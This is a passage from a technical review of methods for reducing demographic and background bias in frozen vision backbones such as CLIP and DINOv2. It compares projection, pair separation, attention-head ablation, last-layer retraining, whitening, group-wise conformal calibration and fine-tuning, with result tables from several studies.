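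In the test on frozen backbones, the researchers first trained the small network to recognise high cheekbones in CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They then froze that network and trained a new linear classifier on the Fair Space to predict whether a person was young, without using gender labels. The table compares the results with those from ordinary training (ERM) of the same architecture, averaged over five random seeds. Average precision measures how well a model ranks correct examples above incorrect ones.

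| Frozen backbone | Average precision, ERM → *FairSplit* | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 96.5 → 93.1 | 21.4 → 9.1 | 23.6 → 4.8 | 174 of 256 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 96.6 → 93.6 | 23.4 → 12.2 | 29.4 → 8.5 | 168 of 256 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 95.2 → 90.9 | 23.5 → 9.1 | 35.3 → 7.1 | 166 of 256 |

*FairSplit* calculates its equalized odds difference by adding the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, so its figures are higher than if it reported only the larger gap. On this measure, the disparity fell by about 80% for both ViT-L/14 backbones. DINOv2 started with a larger disparity than CLIP and lost slightly more precision. The researchers chose the settings on CLIP ViT-L/14 and reused them unchanged for DINOv2, which makes the DINOv2 result more convincing.

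The gains were smaller for recognising cheekbones, the task used to build the Fair Space. DINOv2's equalized odds difference on that task fell only from 19.7 to 11.2 points. The second task was a fairly easy test of transfer, since both tasks used CelebA portraits and the same two groups.

Debiasing reduces precision more when the task is more closely linked to the group. In another experiment on frozen CLIP, the researchers varied the gap between how often men and women smiled. Debiasing lowered average precision by 0.9 points when the gap was 5 points and by 6.7 points when it was 45. This resembles the two-dimensional example, in which projection did more damage when the task and group directions overlapped.

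### Can a non-linear classifier recover the group?

Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. Suppose that in one dimension every woman has the value 0, half of the men have 1 and half have −1. Both averages are zero, so fair PCA removes nothing, but a classifier that uses the distance from zero can separate the groups perfectly.

*FairSplit* tested for this kind of leftover information in four tasks on frozen CLIP ViT-L/14. With ordinary training, a linear probe identified gender from the embedding with over 98% accuracy. On the Fair Space, the linear probe scored 50–64%, but a network with two hidden layers scored 89–97%. HSIC can detect non-linear dependence, and with the right settings it is zero only when two quantities are independent. But training balances the HSIC penalty against accuracy, so some dependence remains.

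The objection is therefore correct about what the embedding contains. It also applies to other methods. On census data, a small network recovered gender about equally well whether the model was trained with *FairSplit*, any of seven other fairness methods or ordinary training. This kind of debiasing is unreliable for hiding a person's gender, for example to protect privacy.

But a classifier trained for another task may not use all the group information it could recover from the embeddings. For the ResNet-18 that predicted "attractive", a linear probe could still identify gender from the Fair Space with 88% accuracy, even though the linear classifier's demographic parity difference had fallen from 52.8 to 18.3 points. With a non-linear classifier, the difference fell less, from 53.7 to 23.1 points.

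In that experiment, the non-linear classifier was trained together with the fairness penalty. If a developer later trained a flexible classifier on a fixed Fair Space without the penalty, more of the disparity could return. The researchers didn't test this. They also ran no probes on DINOv2, so it isn't clear how much gender information a non-linear classifier could recover from its debiased features.

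Completely removing group information would itself cause errors when a label is more common in one group than the other. If 60% of one group and 20% of another truly have a label, a classifier that can't tell the groups apart must have error rates in the two groups that add up to at least 40 percentage points. The example with male and female doctors shows the same conflict between demographic parity and accuracy.

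### When there is more than one shortcut

Text-based methods can fail badly when a dataset contains several spurious correlations. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) tests them on UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Most city cars appear against a city background near an object such as a fire hydrant, while most country cars appear in the countryside near, for example, a cow. In the worst group, the background and the object both point to the wrong type of car.

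An ordinary linear probe on frozen CLIP features classified 38.7% of this group correctly. After debiasing with PRISM or RoboShot, which use a language model to infer the shortcuts from the class names, the same kind of probe scored 3.2% and 8.1%, respectively. The language model was unlikely to infer the second shortcut, because the dataset's creators had pasted those objects into the images. But naming both shortcuts correctly raised PRISM's score only to 17.7%, far below that of the original features.

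Mertia and colleagues suggested that removing one shortcut makes the classifier rely more on the other. The zero-shot results for PRISM-mini, a version of PRISM that uses plain projection, show a sign of this. When correct descriptions replaced guessed ones, accuracy on cars with unusual backgrounds rose from 24.2% to 26.6%, but accuracy on cars with unusual objects fell from 27.4% to 21.0%.

They traced the problem to a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the text directions for background and object. Projecting out one direction would leave about 81% of the other's length, so a classifier could still use it. The overlap explains a failure to remove the second shortcut better than it explains the poor results when both were named, because projection can remove two overlapping directions together. When both were named, the text directions may have matched the images poorly or overlapped with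 the difference between the cars. The second possibility fits the linear probe's results, since its overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.6% with PRISM-mini.

Their own method needs no description of the shortcuts. In CLIP's embedding space, changing only the background of a car reduced similarity almost as much as changing the type of car. Images of different classes that lie unusually close together are therefore likely to share a shortcut. Of the 986 most similar pairs of training images from different classes, 94.8% shared a background or object type, compared with 18.1% of all such pairs.

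The method, a form of pair separation, learns a matrix $W$ that pushes these pairs apart and pulls together dissimilar images of the same class. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between $Wx_i$ and $Wx_j$, the loss is

$$L = \operatorname{mean}_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}}\,[s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}}]_+ \;+\; \operatorname{mean}_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{Q}}\,[m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij}]_+$$

$\mathcal{P}$ contains the similar pairs from different classes, and $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the dissimilar pairs from the same class. The notation $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero, so a pair stops affecting training once it reaches its margin, $m_{\text{push}}$ or $m_{\text{pull}}$. Both terms matter, since worst-group accuracy was 48.4% with only the first and 6.5% with only the second.

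The method compares images only with other images, so it also works on DINOv3. The table shows the accuracy of a linear probe on UrbanCars before and after applying $W$.

| Frozen backbone | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.9% → 90.9% | 38.7% → 83.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 87.7% → 92.5% | 62.9% → 87.1% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | 92.3% → 93.2% | 80.6% → 83.9% |

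Without debiasing, DINOv3 was more than twice as accurate as CLIP on the worst group. Debiasing raised CLIP to DINOv3's level, so the choice of backbone mattered about as much as the debiasing method. However, DINOv3 is a newer model with different training data, so its advantage may not come from learning without captions.

These results come from single runs, and the percentages imply that the worst group has only 62 images, so DINOv3's improvement amounts to two more images classified correctly. CLIP's improvement is far too large to be chance, and its debiased worst-group accuracy averaged 81.2% over three runs. The paper reports CLIP's overall accuracy before debiasing as 81.2% in the main results and 83.9% in this comparison, but the worst-group figure is the same in both.

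Mertia and colleagues also classified faces by age in a dataset with a single, more familiar demographic shortcut, where only 0.5% of training images went against the usual pattern. The advantage over text-based methods was much smaller here. Worst-group accuracy was 78.0% without debiasing, 83.2% with PRISM and 84.0% with pair separation.

Pair separation learns to separate the classes of one task rather than removing group information in general, so a developer has to train a new $W$ for each task. It also needs some training images that break the usual pattern, because without them it can't find pairs from different classes that share a shortcut.

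### Tracing gender bias to four attention heads

Researchers can look for the parts of the network that put group information into the final embedding, instead of changing the embedding itself. A vision transformer contains many attention heads, which combine information from different patches of an image. The network adds their outputs together, so researchers can measure how much each head contributes to the embedding.

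*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* looked for attention heads that carry demographic bias in a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, which has 384 heads. For each occupation in FACET, it compared each head's average output with text embeddings for the occupation and for different genders and ages. It then replaced each suspect head's output with that head's average over all images, so that the output no longer depended on the image.

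This procedure identified four heads for gender, all in the last three layers. Disabling them reduced the average association between gender and predicted occupation from 0.381 to 0.362 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Disabling four random heads in the same layers left the association at 0.381.

The effect was much larger for some occupations. The original model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses and 13.4% as doctors. With the four heads disabled, these figures changed to 55.3% and 29.6%, while the results for male doctors barely changed. A single head in the final layer produced 87% of the reduction in bias for this class. But accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points because the model now misclassified more of them as doctors. The study therefore presents the procedure as a way to locate bias, not to correct it.

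The comparison with random heads favors the suspect heads, because the researchers chose those by trying 2,400 combinations of thresholds on the same images and keeping the one that reduced gender bias most without lowering accuracy. The random heads were not selected this way, so some of the small overall reduction may come from the search. The change for female doctors is harder to explain by the search.

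Age bias didn't have such a clear source. Disabling the three heads most closely linked to age reduced the overall association only from 0.224 to 0.222. It slightly increased the bias for guards, the class with the largest age disparity, where the model recognised 89.3% of younger people but 44.8% of older ones. CLIP may spread information about age across more of the network, which would make it harder to remove. Or the text prompts may describe age poorly, or the important heads may lie in earlier layers, which the study did not examine. The result for guards is uncertain because the images included only 29 older guards.

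## How far does retraining only the classifier go?

Retraining only the final classifier, with the backbone frozen, can raise worst-group accuracy by tens of percentage points. For DINOv2 on CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 20% to 85%. It can work only if the embeddings already separate the classes within the group with the lowest accuracy. Most versions also need group labels for at least some images. Most of the evidence comes from bird images or a single hair-colour task.

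### Why a classifier misses information in the embedding

Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show a bird against the background less common for its type, so ordinary training (ERM) gains little from using the bird's shape in addition to the background.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, identified a second cause: linear classifiers favour features that vary strongly. When a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, logistic regression with a very small penalty on large weights approaches the maximum-margin classifier. This is the shortest weight vector $w$ that gives every training image a margin of at least 1:

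$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every image } i$$

Here $x_i$ is an embedding with the average of all embeddings subtracted, and $y_i$ is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Suppose one direction of the embedding is 3 for water backgrounds and −3 for land backgrounds, while another is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Reaching a margin of 1 using only the background direction takes a weight of 1/3, which adds 1/9 to $\lVert w\rVert^2$. Using only the bird direction takes a weight of 1, which adds 1, or nine times as much.

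The classifier still has to get the 240 exceptions right. But embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so it can fit a few exceptions through incidental details of those images. Such details don't help with new images, so training accuracy can be perfect while test accuracy on waterbirds over land stays low.

The weights of CLIP's zero-shot classifier come from text, so they can also associate an animal with its usual background. In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) found that "a photo of a camel" was strongly similar to pictures of deserts with no camels, and "a photo of a cow" to pictures of empty pastures. When they erased the backgrounds from Waterbirds images, zero-shot accuracy rose for both rare groups, but it fell for waterbirds over water with all three CLIP encoders they tested.

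Dai and Joshi then replaced the text weights with linear probes trained to perform well for all groups. They used a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 and 29 CelebA attributes that are more common in one gender, such as narrow eyes and hats. Worst-group accuracy exceeded 75% for more than 25 of the attributes and 95% for the five easiest. CLIP's image embeddings therefore contain much of what a classifier needs to recognise these attributes in both men and women.

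### What each method trains on

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues, fits a new classifier to a held-out set with equal numbers of images from every group. In a balanced set from Waterbirds, the background no longer predicts the type of bird, so a classifier that uses only the background is wrong half the time. The developer usually draws about ten balanced samples, fits a classifier to each, and averages the classifiers' weights, so that the result doesn't depend on one random selection. Balanced subsampling is simpler and draws a single balanced sample from the training set. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images, because the smallest of the four groups has 56.

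Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) uses the mistakes of an ordinary classifier in place of group labels. If that classifier gives probability $p_i$ to the correct class of held-out image $i$, and $n_{y_i}$ held-out images have the same label, the image receives a weight proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-\gamma p_i}}{n_{y_i}}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an image whose correct class has a probability of 0.1 counts 5.5 times as much as one with the same label and a probability of 0.95. If the ordinary classifier relies on backgrounds, many of the heavily weighted images will be birds against unusual backgrounds. AFR also penalises classifier weights that move far from their original values.

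Last-layer GroupDRO keeps the whole training set and minimises the loss $\ell_g$ of whichever group is doing worst. In practice, each group has a weight $q_g$, and the program alternates between two steps:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta\,\ell_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h\,e^{\eta\,\ell_h}}, \qquad \text{then reduce } \sum_g q_g\,\ell_g$$

With $\eta = 0.05$, a group whose loss is 1 higher than another's gains about 5% in relative weight at every step.

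| Method | Images used to fit the classifier | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Training set | None |
| DFR | Balanced samples of a held-out set | All held-out images |
| AFR | Held-out set, weighted by earlier errors | None for fitting, but usually some for choosing $\gamma$ |
| Balanced subsampling | One balanced sample of the training set | All training images |
| Last-layer GroupDRO | Training set | All training images |

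### Removing background information from CLIP and DINO

Image background seems to affect DINOv2's accuracy much less than CLIP's. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) reports that, before any intervention, accuracy on waterbirds over land was 50.7% for CLIP, 80.0% for DINO and 96.7% for DINOv2. All three backbones were base-size ViTs.

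The paper does not name the classifier it used on each backbone, so these figures are hard to compare. It calls its correction zero-shot, but DINO and DINOv2 have no text encoder, so they need either a trained classifier or a mapping into CLIP's embedding space. CLIP's 50.7% is close to the 45.3% that Chuang and colleagues measured zero-shot with a larger CLIP model. If CLIP used text prompts and the DINO models used trained classifiers, part of the 46-point difference between CLIP and DINOv2 comes from the classifiers.

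The effect of the intervention within each backbone is clearer. Balasubramanian and colleagues split each embedding into the contributions of individual attention heads and other components. They trained linear maps to convert these contributions into CLIP's embedding space, where they could use words such as "beach" and "forest" to identify the components most closely linked to location. They then replaced the output of each of ten such components with its average over the dataset. The table shows accuracy before and after this change.

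| Group | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds over land | 50.7% → 74.6% | 80.0% → 91.1% | 96.7% → 98.1% |
| Landbirds over water | 53.4% → 74.4% | 83.2% → 94.3% | 97.1% → 97.8% |
| Waterbirds over water | 92.0% → 81.4% | 98.5% → 94.4% | 99.4% → 98.9% |
| Landbirds over land | 94.8% → 85.7% | 98.2% → 95.6% | 100.0% → 99.7% |

Removing components adds nothing to an embedding, so the embeddings must already have contained the information that identified the extra birds. For CLIP, the gains on the two rare groups came with losses of 9 to 11 points on the common ones, where the background had been a useful clue. DINOv2's accuracy changed little. Like AFR's fitting step, this method needs no group labels, but its user has to know that location is the misleading feature.

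These results also come from a version of Waterbirds that Balasubramanian and colleagues regenerated without background photographs that already contained birds, so their scores may be higher than they would be on the original.

### The same five methods on four backbones

In a more recent study, *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) remove the uncertainty about the classifier. They fitted the five methods in the table of methods to frozen features from a supervised ResNet-50, CLIP ViT-B/32, DINOv2 ViT-B/14 and a supervised ViT-B/16. The ResNet-50 had an advantage because they trained the whole network on Waterbirds or CelebA before freezing it, but used the other three as released.

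The ResNet-50 results show how much the choice of method can matter. All figures are worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.0% | 41.6% |
| DFR | 81.2% | 85.1% |
| AFR | 68.6% | 43.4% |
| Balanced subsampling | 63.2% | 75.3% |
| Last-layer GroupDRO | 65.4% | 75.7% |

DFR did best on both datasets, but it scored below the published ResNet-50 results (92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA). Octadion and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their deliberately simple training of the network.

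For the other backbones, the paper gives exact figures for the best method and some of the ERM classifiers. The ranges in the next table follow from the limits it gives for the rest.

| Frozen backbone | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, best method | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 51.0% | 81.2% (DFR) | 41.6% | 85.1% (DFR) |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30–63% | 83.8% (DFR) | 30–63% | 90.5% (GroupDRO) |
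| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 84% | 94.9% (DFR) | 20.3% | 84.6% (GroupDRO) |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 30–63% | 87.7% (DFR) | 26.3% | 87.4% (GroupDRO) |

On CelebA, the method mattered far more than the backbone. Every backbone did badly with ERM, and the best method brought all four to between 84.6% and 90.5%. On Waterbirds, the method and the backbone mattered about equally. Switching from ERM to DFR gained 30 points for the ResNet-50, while keeping ERM and switching from the ResNet-50 to DINOv2 gained 33. DINOv2 with ERM matched CLIP with DFR.

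DINOv2 had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and the lowest on CelebA, so a good result on birds is weak evidence of how a backbone will perform across groups of people. DINOv2's curated training data may partly explain this, since curation greatly improved recognition of animal species. Blurring identifiable faces in its web images could also have made hair harder to learn. The experiment can't test either explanation, because the backbones differ in training data, objective and patch size.

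The remaining differences between backbones on CelebA are also uncertain. The test images include only about 280 different blond men, so an accuracy of 85% for this group has a margin of error of about four points either way. The difference between DINOv2 and the supervised ViT is within that margin.

Raising worst-group accuracy can lower overall accuracy. On test images where 95% of birds appeared against their usual background, the CLIP classifier was 93.2% accurate overall with ERM and between 78.3% and 92.8% accurate with the other methods. The DINOv2 classifier was 98.3% accurate with ERM and at most 2.5 points less accurate with the other methods.

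AFR failed on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy was below 3% with CLIP, DINOv2 and the supervised ViT, because the retrained classifier labelled about 86% of people as blond when only about 15% were. Octadion and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$ throughout. Even when they instead chose $\gamma$ using the test images, worst-group accuracy reached only 47.7% with CLIP and 32.7% with DINOv2. Earlier research reported 82.0% for AFR with a better-trained ResNet-50, so the method can work on this task, but its success depends heavily on the classifier whose mistakes it uses.

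### Whitening the features

If classifiers favour the background because it varies more, a developer can rescale the embeddings so that every direction varies equally. This is called whitening. Let the columns of $U$ be the principal directions of the embeddings, and let the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ hold the variances $\lambda_k$ along them. The whitened embedding is

$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2}\,U^{\top}x$$

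If $v_k$ is the classifier's weight on whitened direction $k$, ordinary training on the original embeddings minimises $\sum_k v_k^2/\lambda_k$, which penalises weight on high-variance directions less. Training on the whitened embeddings minimises $\sum_k v_k^2$, which penalises weight on all directions equally. In the earlier example, whitening would largely remove the background's ninefold advantage, and the exceptions would then lead the classifier to rely more on the bird.

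Holstege and colleagues also proved a result for simulated data with more noise dimensions than examples. In one of their settings, a misleading feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and has five times the scale of the true feature. Their formula implies that, with enough data, the whitened classifier's score depends about 46 times as much on the true feature as on the misleading one.

Whitening needs no group labels and no description of the shortcut. With a ResNet-50, it raised an ordinary probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also improved it significantly on CelebA. Combining whitening with DFR or AFR produced further gains on Waterbirds but no significant difference on CelebA. Whitening can make results worse when the number of dimensions is close to the number of images, because it amplifies directions that are almost entirely noise. Holstege and colleagues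 reduced this risk with a statistical correction to the variances.

They found similar benefits from whitening with a DINO ViT-B/16, except that on CelebA standardising worked about as well. Standardising is simpler because it gives each coordinate the same variance without removing the correlations between coordinates. They had first fine-tuned the whole DINO network on each dataset, for 120 passes over Waterbirds and 60 over CelebA, so the result doesn't show how much whitening would help a frozen DINO backbone.

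Standardising the features may also explain part of the weak ERM results on the four frozen backbones. In the whitening study, whitening beat standardising by 23.6 points with the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, and standardising was about 10 points worse than leaving the features alone. Octadion and colleagues standardised the features for every classifier, so some of the improvement they measured from DFR could come from undoing the harm from standardising.

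Whitening helps only when the misleading feature varies more than the useful one. On a language task where the misleading feature was the presence of words such as "not", whitening made no significant difference to an ordinary probe.

### Accurate predictions and reliable prediction sets

A classifier can also output a set of possible labels, instead of one, to show uncertainty. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the true label at a stated rate, such as 90%. This rate is called coverage.

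1. The developer defines a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when the classifier finds label $y$ implausible for image $x$.
2. On a separate calibration set with known labels, the program finds the threshold $\hat q$ that about 90% of the true labels' scores do not exceed.
3. For a new image, the program returns every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

The 90% applies to all images together, not to each group. With CLIP and an ERM classifier on Waterbirds, Octadion and colleagues found that the sets contained the true label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds over land. If the worst group makes up a share $\pi$ of the calibration set, and $F_w$ and $F_r$ are the coverage of that group and of the remaining images, its shortfall from the 90% target is

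$$0.9 - F_w = (1-\pi)\,(F_r - F_w)$$

Waterbirds over land made up 2.5% of the calibration set. Their coverage was 51%, but 91% coverage on the remaining images is enough to bring the total to 90%, so the failure barely shows in the average.

A developer can instead calculate a separate threshold for each group. The table shows worst-group coverage for the same ERM classifiers with one shared threshold and with a threshold per group.

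| Frozen backbone | Waterbirds, shared → per group | CelebA, shared → per group |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 56.4% → 87.0% | 82.1% → 88.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.9% → 85.4% | 82.2% → 88.6% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 81.8% → 88.1% | 81.3% → 88.5% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 64.7% → 86.5% | 80.4% → 88.6% |

With separate thresholds, coverage barely depended on the backbone or the training method. Worst-group coverage varied across training methods by at most 2.4 points, compared with up to 35.8 points with a shared threshold. It stayed slightly below 90%, mainly because the lowest of four noisy estimates tends to fall below their average, which was 90.2%.

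The problem is smaller on CelebA partly because of how the test was designed. Octadion and colleagues resampled the images so that blond men, who are about 1% of the training set, made up 47.5% of the calibration set. This gave blond men a large influence on the shared threshold, when they would have had hardly any in a more realistic calibration set.

A classifier can have good coverage and still be inaccurate. DINOv2's ERM classifier on CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 20.3%, yet even its worst-covered group had 81.3% coverage with a shared threshold. For the least accurate group, at least 61% of the sets must therefore have contained both "blond" and "not blond", which gives the user no information. Separate thresholds can make the sets larger. With CLIP on Waterbirds, they raised the worst group's average from 1.08 to 1.28 labels per set.

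Retraining the classifier can make the sets smaller. With separate thresholds, the best of the four retraining methods gave the worst group smaller sets than ERM in five of the six comparisons where ERM was accurate enough to include. For CLIP on Waterbirds, the average set size fell from 1.28 to 1.16. Octadion and colleagues call this a tendency because their data were too limited to rank the methods.

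Using separate thresholds requires knowing at least part of each new image's group. For each possible bird type, the program uses the threshold for that combination of bird and background, so it needs to know the image's background but not the bird. A linear probe can predict the background from the frozen features. Using predicted instead of true groups changed worst-group coverage by no more than 2 points in 30 of 34 tests. For CelebA, the attribute to predict is gender, which the probes recovered almost perfectly from both CLIP and DINOv2. Octadion and colleagues advise against storing such predictions or using them to make decisions about individuals, who may never have disclosed their gender and may be mislabeled.

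### From birds to household objects

Retraining has also narrowed a gap between regions. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ViT, using five passes over a set of Dollar Street photographs. They then tested the model on other Dollar Street photographs and on GeoDE, which they had not used for retraining.

| Test | Average accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served regions |
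|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 23.5% → 76.8% | 17.12 → 5.47 points |
| GeoDE | 65.4% → 77.0% | 4.86 → 1.64 points |

Both gaps fell by about two-thirds. Although the backbone was trained on labelled ImageNet images, its features could support much more equal recognition than its original classifier provided. This ViT was neither a CLIP nor a DINO model, so the improvement may differ in size for those models.

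Much of the 53-point gain in accuracy on Dollar Street may come from fitting the new dataset. The original classifier could choose only ImageNet labels, which match Dollar Street's categories poorly. The retrained classifier learned from Dollar Street's labels, which would improve accuracy even if every training photograph came from one region. The change in labels could also shrink the regional gap if the ImageNet labels fit African homes worse than European ones.

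The GeoDE result is better evidence of a general improvement, because those photographs come from a different collection. It doesn't show that geographic diversity caused the improvement, though. Retraining the same layer on an equal number of photographs from Europe alone, with the same labels, would show how much of the benefit depends on where the photographs come from. Repeating both experiments with frozen CLIP and DINOv2 features would show whether the result holds for those models.

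### Where retraining falls short

Waterbirds is an easy case for retraining because its creators pasted the same kinds of bird onto both land and water backgrounds, so the classifier only has to stop using the background. But groups of people and places can differ in the thing the classifier has to recognise. An open fire and a gas cooker are both stoves but look very different, and retraining the classifier can't add a distinction that the embeddings lack.

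CLIP's gap on disability objects is an example of this limit. Massiceti and colleagues used example images to nearly close the gap when each object appeared alone. They did not manage this in cluttered scenes, where the embeddings may represent small objects poorly.

CelebA contains photos of real people, but the standard test covers only hair colour and two gender labels. A classifier balanced by hair colour and gender can still treat age groups or skin tones unequally. Balancing more attributes divides the data into smaller groups. With seven race groups, two genders, three age bands and two possible answers, DFR would need examples from 84 groups.

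Even with only four groups, a balanced sample can be very small. The held-out set that Octadion and colleagues used for DFR on CelebA contained 81 blond men, so each balanced sample had at most 324 images. The Waterbirds validation set that Holstege and colleagues used had only 13 waterbirds over land, which limits a balanced sample to 52 images. By comparison, a classifier for CLIP ViT-B/32 has 512 weights to fit, and one for the ResNet-50 has 2,048.

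Developers often have no group labels, because nobody collected them or because the law restricts their use. Whitening and NeuronTune don't need them. NeuronTune drops features that tend to have high values when the classifier makes mistakes. But without group labels on a test set, a developer can't measure whether the worst-served group has benefited.

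## Does fine-tuning the backbone remove what pre-training put in?

Fine-tuning updates the backbone's weights, so it can remove much of a bias learned in pre-training, but only if the fine-tuning images contradict that bias. Skewed fine-tuning images can leave the bias in place or add a new one. Most of the controlled evidence comes from ResNets, and very little from CLIP or DINO.

### Why a bias might survive

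Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, argued that biases from pre-training can persist even when a developer has chosen the new data carefully. They illustrated this with a linear classifier. Each training step on an image with features $x$ and label $y$ (0 or 1) changes the weights $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\sigma(w\cdot x)-y\big)\,x$$

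Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. Each update to $w$ is a multiple of one fine-tuning image's features. If a direction $v$ is absent from every fine-tuning image ($v\cdot x = 0$), then $w\cdot v$ never changes and the classifier relies on $v$ as much as before.

Deep networks behaved similarly. Salman and colleagues trained a model to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people. They then fine-tuned it on photographs with no people. The model's predictions still depended heavily on whether a person was present, even when fine-tuning updated the whole network.

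Salman and colleagues also planted an artificial bias by adding a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures. When the fine-tuning images had the square spread evenly across all classes, updating the whole network removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it. Similarly, a model pre-trained on a CelebA subset full of older men and younger women still associated men with "old" after the researchers retrained only its last layer on a balanced set.

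That seems to conflict with the large gains from last-layer retraining on CLIP and DINOv2. One possible reason is that Salman and colleagues' backbone had learned from skewed data only to sort faces by age, so its features may have contained less information for a new classifier to use.

### How much correction does a biased backbone need?

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They updated every layer, and suggested that Salman and colleagues had found more persistent bias because they froze layers. Freezing is not the whole explanation, since the bias in the dog experiment survived full fine-tuning on images that contained no evidence against it.

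Wang and Russakovsky created a backbone with a known bias by training a ResNet-50 from scratch to tell men from women in CelebA. They trained three control backbones to recognise hats, fringes and "chubby" faces. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes and compared false-positive rates for men and women.

For seven attributes, the gender-trained backbone produced no more bias than the controls. It produced more for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. The backbone mattered more when there were few images, when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when gender was easier to see than the attribute. The difference between the backbones disappeared at around 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

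Wang and Russakovsky then tested how much a developer would have to change the fine-tuning data. They used one backbone with random weights and four ordinary pre-trained ones, including MoCo, which, like DINO, learns without captions. In the test data, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The researchers varied this share in the fine-tuning data by choosing different images or reweighting the existing ones.

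The table shows the results for MoCo. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random face with the attribute than to one without it. The bias is how many points more often the model wrongly assigned the attribute to men than to women.

| Share of women among fine-tuning faces with the attribute | AUC, different images | Bias, different images | AUC, reweighted | Bias, reweighted |
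|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test data | 0.88 | 46 | 0.892 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.886 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

Moving from 20% to 40% removed almost 90% of the bias and lowered AUC by about 0.03. Reweighting needs no new photographs, but it removed only about 60% of the bias. With 128 images instead of 1,024, the data had to change more to reduce the bias.

The approach also worked for recognising chairs in everyday scenes, although the initial bias there was small. A backbone pre-trained on pictures of places had a false-positive difference of 2.4 points, which fell to 0.2 with no loss of AUC. In each case, the developer needs gender labels and has to know which bias to correct. Wang and Russakovsky changed one correlation at a time, so their experiments don't show how correcting for gender affects bias by age or skin tone.

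### Adding missing kinds of object

A backbone can also be biased because its pre-training data included only one version of an object, such as pump soap but not bar soap. Wang and Russakovsky simulated this problem by treating pairs of facial attributes as two versions of one category. For example, they counted both blond and brown hair as "light hair". They pre-trained one backbone on each version, then fine-tuned both on CelebA.

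When 10% of the positive fine-tuning examples showed a version that a backbone had not seen in pre-training, that backbone did worse on the version than one that had seen it. Raising the share to 30% closed the gap for 6 of 12 pairs with 128 fine-tuning images and for 8 of 12 with 1,024.

They tried the same idea on 15 kinds of household object. They fine-tuned one backbone pre-trained on ImageNet and another pre-trained on GeoDE, using 128 photographs, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, whose images come mostly from richer countries. Top-five accuracy on Dollar Street was 8.4% for the ImageNet backbone and 13.1% for the GeoDE backbone. Doubling Dollar Street's share to 20%, or about 13 more photographs, raised the ImageNet backbone's accuracy to 21.7%.

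So a few relevant photographs helped more than a more diverse pre-training set. But the GeoDE backbone might have improved with those photographs too, and an accuracy of 21.7% is still very low. The figures are averages over Dollar Street, so the gap between rich and poor households may not have narrowed.

### Does bias in CLIP predict bias in systems built on it?

Developers often connect CLIP to a language model to caption images or answer questions about them. If CLIP's biases persist in such systems, a more biased CLIP model should produce a more biased system. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenCLIP models in *From Global to Local*.

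They began by measuring bias in 29 models on about 4,600 web photographs of people. For each group, they calculated how often the correct caption was among a model's five closest matches. If $r_a$ is this rate for group $a$ and there are $n$ groups, the bias is

$$d = \sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{1/n}, \qquad p_a = \frac{r_a}{\sum_b r_b}$$

The score is zero when all groups have the same rate. Ramos and colleagues calculated it for the whole dataset and for five sets of similar images, such as people playing sport or holding guitars.

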